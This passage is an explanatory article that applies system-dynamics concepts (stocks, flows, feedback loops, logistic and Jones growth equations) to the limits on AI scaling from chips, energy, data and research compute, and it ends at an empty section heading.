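# Limits to growth in AI scaling: how shortages of chips, data, people and energy can slow a self-reinforcing loop

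## How AI progress feeds on itself, and what it needs to continue

AI scaling is the practice of making artificial intelligence systems more capable by training larger models on more data with more computing power (compute). Scaling partly sustains itself. Better systems attract money for larger training runs and take over some AI research work, and both lead to still better systems. But scaling also depends on things that AI companies cannot produce at will, such as advanced chips, electricity, usable data and skilled researchers. Experts disagree about whether and when a shortage of one of these will slow AI progress. Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from system dynamics, a method of modelling how the quantities in a complex system affect one another over time. It grew out of 1950s work on managing industrial firms.

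### Stocks, flows, loops and lead times

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. Donella Meadows explains the terms with a car dealership in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of her textbook *Thinking in Systems* (2008). The cars on the lot are a stock, deliveries from the factory are a flow into it, and sales are a flow out. The lot can keep filling while deliveries fall, as long as deliveries still exceed sales. In a later chapter, *Why Systems Surprise Us*, Meadows complains that economic news follows a country's yearly output, a flow, and neglects the stock of factories and farms that produce it. The same mistake is easy to make with AI hardware, because headlines report quarterly chip sales, while the size of the training run a company can attempt depends on the chips it has already installed.

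The dealer in the example wants enough cars to cover ten days of sales, so she orders fewer when the lot is full and more when it runs low. This is a balancing loop, a chain of causes in which growth in a quantity creates pressure against further growth. In a reinforcing loop, growth leads to more growth. Meadows finds one in the car industry as a whole, where higher production creates jobs, people with jobs buy cars, and the extra sales lead to still higher production. The loop also runs in reverse, with lower production leading to fewer jobs and fewer sales.

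Lead time is the delay between ordering something and being able to use it, which is five days for the dealer's cars. Meadows adds two more delays. The dealer averages the last five days of sales before she accepts that a trend is real, and each order makes up only a third of any shortfall. Customer demand then rises by 10 per cent and stays there. Without the delays, the stock of cars would settle smoothly at a new level, but with them it swings up and down. The lot empties while the orders are on their way, so the dealer orders still more. When the cars arrive, they overfill the lot, and she cuts back too far. Reacting faster makes the swings worse, while spreading each correction over six days instead of three makes them smaller. Buyers of AI chips and electricity have the same problem, with lead times of months or years.

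### The limits-to-growth pattern

*The Limits to Growth* (Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and colleagues, 1972) used system dynamics to build a computer model of the world economy, covering population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. The work was done for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems. The book's simplest example of a reinforcing loop is a bank account. A deposit of $100 at 7 per cent interest earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, and it doubles in about ten years. Industrial capital grows in a similar way because some of what factories make is equipment for new factories, although a large plant can take several years to build. Growth of this kind gives little warning of a limit. If a water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond on the thirtieth day, it covers only half the pond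 on the twenty-ninth.

The team then removed limits from the model one at a time. When they doubled the world's resources and cut industry's resource use per unit of output to a quarter, rising pollution ended growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short. Doubling farmland yields brought the pollution crisis back, because industry had grown so much. Even with all of these measures and perfect birth control, growth stopped before 2100. Meadows and colleagues stressed that none of the runs was a prediction, and the model left out most of the ways societies might respond.

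The finding that relieving one shortage exposes the next also applies to AI. The collapse that followed in the model runs applies less well, because it came from eroded land, depleted resources and accumulated pollution, whereas a company that has to wait for new chips keeps the ones it has.

The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes Basics* (2016) credits Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) with introducing "system archetypes" to a broad management audience. An archetype is a structure of loops that appears in many unrelated systems. The "limits to growth" archetype joins a reinforcing loop, which drives the growth, to a balancing loop, which strengthens as the system nears some limit and eventually dominates. Meadows holds that every growing physical system contains both, since nothing physical can grow forever in a finite environment. Managers conclude from this pattern that they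 should work on removing the limit rather than push harder on the growth.

Accounts of the archetype differ on how growth ends. *TB871*, Belshaw's blog post about an Open University course, quotes course material in which the limit often stops the reinforcing loop "quite suddenly". *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) applies the archetype to AI scaling and shows growth slowing gradually towards an equilibrium. Either can happen, depending on the delays in the system and how abruptly the limit takes effect.

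### Four loops in AI development

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI: software, chip design and chip production. A fourth loop, through money, currently pays for most of the growth in hardware.

In the software loop, AI helps improve the methods and data that go into the next AI. Software includes training algorithms, improvements that developers add after the main training, ways of using more compute while a model works on an answer, and synthetic data (training material that AI generates). A researcher, human or artificial, proposes a change, trains a small model to test it, and keeps the change if it helps. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes two inputs to this process, the labour of thinking up better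 algorithms and the compute for experiments that test them. Better AI does more of this labour, which produces better software and so better AI.

This loop can run without new factories. For that reason, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says it could cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone. Progress would accelerate if each improvement added more research ability than the next one required. In that case, the essay argues, hardware constraints would not keep AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. This is a strong claim, because experiments run on hardware. The loop would still depend on a fixed amount of compute, and how much that would slow progress is an open question.

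The money loop starts when a more capable system brings in revenue or attracts investors who expect it to. Developers spend the money on chips and data centres for a larger training run, which produces a more capable system. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the compute used to train machine-learning models doubled about every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Growth sped up partly because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer; better chips alone cannot explain the change.

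Investors have funded AI well ahead of revenue. Bhardwaj and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate that the largest technology companies needed about $600 billion of annual revenue to break even on their AI data centres, and were about $500 billion short. Spending and revenue have both changed a lot since then, so that figure is out of date, but the loop still depends on investors' expectations. If investors lose confidence, the loop can slow while the technology is still improving. Diminishing returns could cause them to lose confidence. In another estimate in the paper, increasing the computing budget tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million, raises the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests only from about 65 to about 75 per cent. That comparison changes only the budget, however, and in practice better software keeps lowering the price of a given result.

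A third route is chip design. Davidson and colleagues include in this all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. AI could do some of this work faster, and the better chips would then be used to train better AI. But the gain comes only with new hardware, whereas a better algorithm makes better use of existing chips.

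In the chip-production loop, AI and robots would build more chips, along with the factories and power supply that chips require. People still do most of the construction, so for now production expands mainly because the money loop pays for it.

The table gives rough times for the links in each loop.

| Loop | What feeds back | Faster links | Slower links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI improves algorithms and data | Days: writing code, running small trials | Months: a large final training run |
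| Money | Capability brings revenue and investment, which buy compute | Months: sales and funding rounds | Years: new data centres and their power supply |
| Chip design | AI designs better chips | Days to months: drafting and checking parts of a design | Years: bringing a new generation into volume production |
| Chip production | AI and robots build more chips | Months: making chips in an existing factory | Years: building a factory and the machines for it |

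The loops also change one another's limits. One test Meadows recommends for any model is to ask what drives its driving factors. A forecast that treats chip supply as fixed fails this test if high profits from AI lead chipmakers to build more factories. It would also be wrong to assume that more money produces more chips immediately, because factories take years to build.

### The inputs, and how to add them up

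Compute has three main uses in AI development. Training compute goes into final training runs, experiment compute into research trials, and inference compute into running finished models for customers or the company's own staff. All three use the same supply of chips, so a company that serves more customers may have fewer left for research. AI development also needs researchers, whose work AI systems can partly do, and data, including text, images, computer code and records of people or machines carrying out tasks. It needs electricity too. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, required about 27 megawatts, based on 16,000 processors that each drew up to 1.7 kilowatts with cooling.

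Better software can do the work of additional chips, and two further terms express this. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability; it doubles when the compute needed halves. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A company that uses ten times as much physical compute, with algorithms that need a tenth as much for the same result, has raised its effective compute a hundredfold. Researchers often count these gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they can be added instead of multiplied, so one from hardware and one from software make two. The measure is approximate because a new algorithm may halve the compute needed for one skill and do little for another, while extra chips don't favor particular skills in quite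 the same way.

### What it means for the loop to saturate

Saturation can mean that AI reaches a hard ceiling, that growth slows to the pace of its slowest necessary input, or that growth stalls temporarily while supply catches up. When forecasters don't specify which meaning they intend, their forecasts can appear to disagree when they do not.

A hard ceiling is a level beyond which more effort and inputs bring no further gain. In a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and colleagues estimate how far away the physical ceilings on effective compute are. For software, they start from the human brain. They assume that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and in February 2025 they guessed that training GPT-6 would take about 10^29. If an operation is equally useful in both, training could become 10^5 times more efficient before it matched the brain.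 They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best algorithms. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

Their ceiling for chip technology comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit. Current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. If each operation erases about ten bits, the limit would allow about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That leaves room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement, only two of them with the present kind of chip. They base the ceiling for chip production on energy. They estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together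 these increases would allow about five orders of magnitude of growth, and capturing the sun's whole output would add nine more.

| Source of growth | Room before the physical ceiling, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) |
| Chip technology | about 6 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| All of the above | about 24 |
| All of the above, with the sun's entire output | about 33 |

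The software figure is very uncertain. Its range spans a factor of a hundred million, and it depends on a guess about a model that did not yet exist and an assumed equivalence between brains and computers. Even the low end leaves room for a billionfold improvement, so a physical ceiling is unlikely to cause a slowdown within the next few years. Davidson and colleagues exclude human constraints from these estimates, and they point out that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does.

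Growth at the pace of the slowest input has no such end point. Progress continues, but one scarce input, the binding constraint, limits its speed, and adding more of the other inputs helps little. Suppose AI systems double the number of promising research ideas every three months, experiment compute doubles once a year, and every idea needs a trial of the same size. The number of tested ideas then doubles once a year, and the untested ones pile up. Real laboratories have more flexibility, since they can run smaller trials or choose more carefully which ideas to test. How much flexibility they have is one of the main disputes about the software loop.

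A temporary stall happens because new capacity takes time to build. When demand for chips or power jumps, suppliers start building, and growth slows until the new capacity opens. Growth then picks up again, possibly with a surplus, as happened on the car dealer's lot. The electricity shortage that Bhardwaj and colleagues list among the barriers to scaling is partly a stall of this kind, because existing contracts tie up the available power and new sources are slow to build. A run of such stalls, each in a different input, could look like a permanently lower rate of growth.

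All three cases initially produce the same bend in a graph of AI progress, so a slow year doesn't prove any one of them. More of the scarce input would speed progress up again in two of the cases, but not at a hard ceiling. For those two, the useful evidence is how fast supply of that input can grow over the long run and how much new capacity is already under construction.

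## Stock-and-flow models of growth under a limit

The simplest equation for growth under a limit is the logistic equation. It describes one stock, x, such as the number of AI chips in use:

dx/dt = ax − bx²

The left-hand side is the rate at which the stock changes. The term ax is a reinforcing loop, in which more chips bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. The term bx² is a balancing loop, and could stand for electricity prices that rise as more chips draw power. While x is small, bx² is much smaller than ax, and the stock grows almost exponentially at the rate a. But bx² grows faster than ax, and growth stops when the two become equal, at x = a/b.

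The balancing loop becomes dominant well before that point. Richardson (1984), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, defines dominance by how a small addition to the stock affects its growth. If the addition makes the stock grow faster, the reinforcing loop dominates, and if it makes the stock grow more slowly, the balancing loop does. For the logistic equation the effect is a − 2bx, which turns negative when x passes a/2b, half the maximum. The number of chips arriving each year therefore rises until the stock reaches that halfway point, then falls. Richardson also shows that dominance can never shift between loops in a model with one stock and only linear relationships. A modeller has to add a nonlinear term, such as the squared term here, and the choice of that term determines how growth ends.

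The number of loops in a model depends partly on how someone writes the equation. *Dominance Analysis Using Pathway Force Decomposition* gives two equivalent versions of logistic growth, one with a single balancing loop and one with three.

Logistic growth, like the spread of the water lily on its pond, gives little warning of its limit. When the stock has reached a tenth of its maximum, its percentage growth rate is still 90 per cent of what it was at the start. A stock that initially doubles every year needs only about 6.6 years to go from 1 to 50 per cent of its maximum, and another 6.6 to reach 99 per cent.

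Most limits on AI rise over time because suppliers keep building. The equation dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K) can include this, where x is the stock, a is its growth rate without a limit, and K is the maximum. If K grows at a rate g that is lower than a, the stock settles at a fixed fraction of the limit, 1 − g/a, and then grows at the rate g. For example, if AI computing would triple every year with unlimited power, but the available power grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the continuous rates are about 1.10 and 0.41. Computing then settles at about 63 per cent of the limit set by power and grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same rate as power.

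A reinforcing loop can also fade without meeting any limit. Richardson gives the example of consumer spending, where one person's spending becomes another's income. If people spend 80 per cent of their income, each round of spending is smaller than the last, and total income settles at five times the outside money that started the process. The money loop in AI would do the same if every dollar spent on AI led to only 80 cents of further spending.

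### Lead times and over-ordering

In the logistic equation the balancing loop acts immediately. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation*, a teaching page that draws on a textbook by the MIT system dynamicist John Sterman, explains that a delay in this loop makes the stock swing around a fixed limit. These swings are like those on the car dealer's lot. Their size depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay. If the balancing term responds to the size of the stock some years earlier, the swings die out when this product is below about 1.57 and persist when it is above. For a stock that would triple every year without the limit, a two-year delay gives a product of 2.2, so the swings persist. A six-month delay gives 0.55, and they fade.

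Companies can try to avoid such swings by forecasting demand, but a forecast can make them worse. Suppose demand for AI computing triples every year and new capacity takes two years to build. If a company orders only enough for current demand, demand will be nine times as large when the capacity arrives. Its planners learn from this and next time plan for nine times current demand. If growth then drops to 1.5 times a year, demand after two years is only 2.25 times its starting level, and the company has four times the capacity it needs. At that rate, demand would take almost another three and a half years to catch up.

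The general rule is:

capacity ÷ demand = (expected growth factor ÷ actual growth factor)^(lead time in years)

With the same mistaken forecast, a one-year lead time would leave the company with twice the capacity it needs, and a three-year lead time would leave it with eight times as much as it needs. The same rule applies when the forecast is too low. Planners who expect growth of 1.5 times a year and get a tripling each year have only a quarter of the capacity they need after two years. Both mistakes can slow the money loop, since a shortage limits what the company can sell and a glut can frighten its investors.

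A slowdown in growth affects suppliers more than their customers. If the number of chips a company needs rises from 100,000 to 300,000 in one year and to 450,000 in the next, its use grows by half in the second year, but its purchases, and so the chipmaker's sales, fall by a quarter, from 200,000 to 150,000. Memory-chip makers have a long history of such booms and slumps.

### Running out of a finite stock

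Some resources don't renew themselves at all. Suppose yearly use of such a resource starts at D and grows continuously at a rate r. After t years, total use is (D/r)(e^(rt) − 1). Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, set this equal to the original stock, R, and solve for the time at which it runs out:

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rR/D)

The stock is inside the logarithm, so a much larger stock adds little time. Unless the stock is small, making it ten times larger adds about ln(10)/r years, which is about 15 years when r is 0.15. If use grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, r is about 1.19 and the extra time is less than two years.

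| Time the stock would last at today's use | Time it lasts if r = 0.03 | If r = 0.15 | If use grows 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 46 years | 18 years | 4.0 years |
| 1,000 years | 114 years | 33 years | 5.9 years |
| 10,000 years | 190 years | 49 years | 7.9 years |

This calculation suits fuels, which people can burn only once. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, so data reaches its limit when a single training run needs the whole stock. The time until then is (1/r) × ln(R/D), where D now means the size of today's training set. As before, a tenfold larger stock adds ln(10)/r years. Electricity and new chips are flows, limited by how much suppliers can deliver in a year.

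Nachtrieb, of MIT's business school, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, apply the formula to the world's energy. The largest stock they consider is deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day use as fuel. They estimate that it holds 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough for 25 billion years at the present 633 exajoules a year. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would last about 147 years. At that growth rate, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after 67 years.

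These dates are too early because the calculation applies the growth rate of data-centre power to all the energy people use. Climate Interactive, a non-profit that builds climate simulators, cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is about 1/360 of the 633 exajoules. Starting from this amount makes each date ln(360)/0.15, or about 39 years, later. Counting only the data centres focused on AI, which used about a third of that electricity, adds another seven years.

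Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation in which AI's energy demand grows by 15 per cent a year and all other demand by 2 per cent. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out around 2200. Orders for new capacity stay in a supply line until construction is finished, but supply still keeps up with demand until the resources run out. The simulation therefore shows that growth of 15 per cent a year must end eventually, but provides little evidence about the next decade. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI sooner, including electricity prices and a shortage of human-written text.

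### Models of data-centre growth

People have extrapolated computing's electricity use before and been badly wrong. *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 *Forbes* article suggesting that the internet and personal computers would use nearly half of US electricity within a decade. By the mid-2000s, computing and the internet used a few per cent of it. Data centres' worldwide electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, then grew by 56 per cent over the next five years and only slightly after that. Operators had learned to run more work on each server and use less power for cooling.

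Özgün and colleagues, who work at the Norwegian advisory company DNV, built a system dynamics model to find out whether AI will follow the same course. It runs from 1980 to 2060 and treats AI and general computing separately. When demand exceeds capacity, operators want to build, but a shortage of power or chips may stop them:

share of desired data centres that operators can build = the smaller of (available grid power ÷ power required) and (available chips ÷ chips required)

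If the grid can supply 60 per cent of the power operators need and chipmakers can supply 80 per cent of the chips, operators build 60 per cent of what they want. Doubling the supply of chips would not let them build more. In this model the limit has no direct effect until it binds, whereas in the logistic equation it slows growth slightly from the start.

Five reinforcing and four balancing loops determine how the quantities in this formula change. In one reinforcing loop, rising demand leads to investment in the grid and, after a delay, room for more data centres. In another, chip prices fall as manufacturers gain experience, which makes computing cheaper and raises demand for chips. In one balancing loop, high energy costs lead operators to choose more efficient chips, and in another, new data centres close the gap in supply that led operators to build them.

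In Özgün and colleagues' results for North America, data centres' energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060. AI overtakes general computing, in the 2030s according to the abstract but in the 2040s according to the results. The grid isn't a constraint in the main run, where it can expand by up to 15 gigawatts a year. When the available grid power is cut to a half or a quarter, AI's power capacity and energy use fall in proportion from the 2030s, while general computing is unaffected. Because the cuts were assumptions, these runs show how sensitive AI is to power supply in the model, but aren't evidence that such a shortage will occur.

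When Özgün and colleagues halved the computing performance of new chips in their model, total energy demand fell drastically. Demand for computing in the model depends on price and quality, so customers presumably bought much less of it, which outweighed any extra electricity the worse chips needed for the same work.

In July 2026 a second model of data-centre growth became available, as part of the climate-policy simulator En-ROADS. Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026) describes it as a way to explore growing energy demand and its effect on the climate. The module multiplies four quantities:

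electricity use = population × GDP per person × computing per unit of GDP × electricity per unit of computing

The limit is in the third quantity, computing per unit of GDP. Climate Interactive explains that it grows quickly at first, then levels off because the remaining parts of the economy have less use for computing. Growth in this model slows because customers run short of good uses for AI, whereas operators can run short of power or chips in the model by Özgün and colleagues.

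Three reinforcing loops raise demand. As people use AI, it improves and they find new applications for it. Experience also lowers the cost of computing, which leads people to use more of it, a response economists call a rebound effect. Finally, AI can make the whole economy more productive, and a larger economy uses more computing. Climate Interactive considers this last effect so uncertain that its standard scenario sets it to zero. The two balancing loops limit growth through the cost of infrastructure and the energy needed for each computation. Experience reduces both, so these loops restrain growth less over time.

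In the standard scenario, data centres' electricity use rises from about 810 terawatt-hours in 2026 to nearly 6,500 in 2100, an average increase of just under 3 per cent a year. Nachtrieb and Smith, by contrast, assume 15 per cent a year for AI. The 2026 figure is also much higher than the IEA's 485 terawatt-hours for 2025. One year of growth can hardly explain the gap, so the two figures probably count different things. Users can adjust the strength of most of the loops over wide ranges, because Climate Interactive considers the growth of AI highly uncertain.

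Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a different delay. AI's emissions are growing now, but the reductions it might make possible elsewhere will take years. They call the difference a "carbon debt" and point out that the extra warming would last for decades to millennia even if AI eventually offset those emissions. Without climate policies, they expect rebound effects to reduce or reverse the savings from greater efficiency.

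Public harm from AI could eventually limit its development if governments respond with regulation. A 2026 blog post, *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, describes a stock-and-flow model of this kind, with loops connecting AI development, public harm and regulation.

### Adding AI to the *Limits to Growth* model

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, use the 2004 revision of the world model behind *The Limits to Growth*. They assign a share of industrial output to AI and multiply it by estimates of the carbon emissions and electronic waste per unit of AI spending. They add the result to the model's stock of long-lived pollution, alongside pollution from industry and farming. They leave everything else unchanged, including resource use and labour productivity.

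With AI added, pollution peaks later and 4 per cent higher. It also falls more slowly afterwards, so by 2100 it is 45 per cent above the run without AI. Pollution was bound to rise, since the only change was an extra source of it. The size of the increase is very uncertain. Guliyeva and colleagues warn that every added coefficient could shift by a factor of ten as evidence improves. They first tried to build a separate AI sector, but this needed more data, and they present the simpler version as a proof of concept.

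Critics of the world model objected in 1973 that small changes to a few of its coefficients could turn growth into collapse, and the economist William Nordhaus complained that its makers had not fitted it to economic data. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, replied that the model's purpose was to explore how policies and feedback interact.

Guliyeva and colleagues report that Turner compared the model's runs with real data in 2008 and found that the years 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run, which ends in collapse when resources run out. Herrington used data up to 2020 and found that two other runs fitted best. One ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other assumes exceptionally fast technological progress and ends in a decline without collapse. Researchers therefore could not yet tell from the data whether to expect a collapse or a milder decline.

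### Diagrams without equations

Bhardwaj and colleagues use no equations or simulations. Their main diagram of AI scaling contains six reinforcing loops, including competition, hype and investment in infrastructure, and only one balancing loop, models' limited capacity to benefit from further scaling. Having more reinforcing loops does not mean that the forces for growth are stronger, because a single balancing loop is enough to stop growth completely in the two-loop form of the logistic equation.

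Other diagrams by Bhardwaj and colleagues show how attempts to remove a limit can fail. AI-generated training data can relieve a shortage of human-written text, but it may also lower the quality of the data available later. New power plants can relieve an energy shortage while drawing attention away from using less energy. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn of overshoot and collapse, in which growth damages the resource it depends on. In the logistic equation, the maximum would then fall as the stock grows. They suggest that training data could follow this pattern if AI-written text fills the web and later models learn from it.

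Richardson criticised diagrams of this general type in 1986 and restated the criticism in 1997, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, after a new way of labelling the arrows had become popular. He explains that many diagrams mark an arrow "S" if a change in one quantity moves the other in the same direction, and "O" if it moves the other in the opposite direction. In a simple diagram of an epidemic in which nobody recovers, the arrow from new infections to the number of sick people gets an "S". But when new infections slow down, the number of sick people still rises, because new infections are a flow that adds to the stock of sick people. Every feedback loop in a complete model contains a stock, so every loop has at least one arrow with this problem. Richardson recommends plus and minus signs, which can also mean "adds to" and "subtracts from", preferably with boxes around the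 stocks.

An arrow from investment to computing capacity can mislead in the same way, since capacity can keep growing while investment falls. Better labels would prevent this mistake, but a diagram would still lack the growth rates and delays that determine whether AI levels off, oscillates or collapses. The diagrams by Bhardwaj and colleagues help in deciding which effects a numerical model should include, but they can't show that overshoot and collapse is likely.

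### Whether better AI speeds up AI research

These studies differ in how they explain demand for AI, and none of them includes the software loop, in which AI systems help to develop better AI.

| Study | What drives AI's growth | Closest link to AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Özgün and colleagues | Internet access, willingness to pay, price and quality | None; chips improve through research over time and manufacturing experience |
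| Climate Interactive (En-ROADS) | Economic growth, falling costs and new uses | AI improves as people use it |
| Sterman and Turliuk | AI's effect on economic growth, and rebound effects | Indirect; AI can enlarge the economy that uses it |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | An assumed growth rate of 15 per cent a year | None |
| Guliyeva and colleagues | An assumed share of industrial output | None; AI only adds pollution |
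| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Investment, competition and hype | Better models attract money for larger ones |

The omission matters most when a limit begins to bind. If power became scarce, better algorithms might let AI keep improving even if the number of data centres stopped growing. Faster progress could also raise demand well above what these models assume. Their results apply to the growth of data centres and energy use, not to how fast AI itself will improve. Economists have begun to model the missing feedback. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), automated research speeds up further research and also raises the economic output that pays for it.

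## Growth models of AI research with compute held fixed

Economists who study long-run growth treat new ideas as the output of research, and their equations can describe AI research too. These growth models include the software loop that the data-centre models lack. Most keep the number of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate.

### The Jones equation and its three regimes

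The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

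growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Because A is in the denominator, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, which creates a balancing loop. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves whenever the technology doubles. Technology has no maximum here, unlike the stock in the logistic equation, but its growth keeps slowing. Industries have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required much more research labour over time.

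AI adds a reinforcing loop. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, an improvement that halves the computing each system needs lets a company run twice as many of them, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Whether it rises or falls depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

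Forethought's essay on automating AI research illustrates the possible outcomes with a fixed set of chips running AI researchers that write papers. At first the chips can run only one researcher, which writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The chips can then run two researchers, later four, and so on, but each doubling takes more papers than the last.

| Papers needed for each doubling | r | Time for the first three doublings | Outcome |
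|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as for the last | 0.63 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | Growth fizzles out |
| Twice as many | 1 | 2, 2 and 2 months | Steady exponential growth |
| One and a half times as many | 1.7 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Growth accelerates |

In the last case, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real software would not keep doubling forever, because r has to fall towards zero as software approaches its physical limits. Growth is steady only if r is exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. Forethought suggests, however, that governments could keep growth close to steady by tightening and loosening restrictions, as they did with COVID lockdowns.

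Software can improve quickly for a while even as progress slows. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software improves roughly thirtyfold in about ten months. With the same first doubling and an r of 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the one before, and the fifth takes less than five days.

### Estimates of the returns to research

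Researchers can estimate r from the years in which people did almost all the work. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the Jones equation settles into steady growth too, and the two rates give r:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

The table shows estimates for several kinds of software. All but the last come from researchers connected with Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Forethought roughly calculated the last by comparing efficiency gains of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

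| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they come from a period when computing power was also growing quickly. If the extra chips helped researchers find better algorithms, an estimate that counts only people overstates the researchers' contribution. Several of the estimates also measure the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of AI systems a company can deploy as researchers depends on the efficiency of running one.

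Forethought tries to correct for such problems. It raises r by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run and for faster thinking, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed. These corrections are judgements, and the final range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, so it doesn't show whether a fizzle or an explosion is more likely.

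Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

Training time could slow the loop. In the equation, every improvement feeds back immediately, but a large training run can take three months or more. A company that had to train each new generation for three months would get only four generations a year, however good its researchers were. Forethought argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. That would keep the loop accelerating, but each generation would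 improve less than it otherwise could. Developers could also keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### The ceiling when experiments need compute

So far, research effort has depended only on labour, human or artificial. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other:

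R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the compute available for experiments and L is labour. Both start at 1, so R also starts at 1. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K still at 1 and unlimited labour, only the first term remains:

ceiling on R = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the ceiling for several elasticities, along with the research effort that finite amounts of labour would produce.

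| Elasticity of substitution, σ | R with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 10/11 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

A small difference in σ changes the ceiling greatly but has little effect until labour has grown a great deal, so data from a period in which labour grew tenfold could hardly distinguish the last three rows. The ceiling also depends on the equal weights in the formula. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, an elasticity of 2/3 would give a ceiling of 2.25 instead of 4.

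The ceiling does more than limit the speed of progress. When research effort stops growing, the Jones equation returns to the case of a fixed number of researchers, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. The growth rate must be back below its starting value by the time software has improved by a factor of:

ceiling^r

If r is 1.2, this factor is about 5 for a ceiling of 4, and 64 for a ceiling of 32. Therefore, if the number of useful experiments stays fixed, any elasticity below 1 eventually ends the acceleration.

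### Replies to the compute objection

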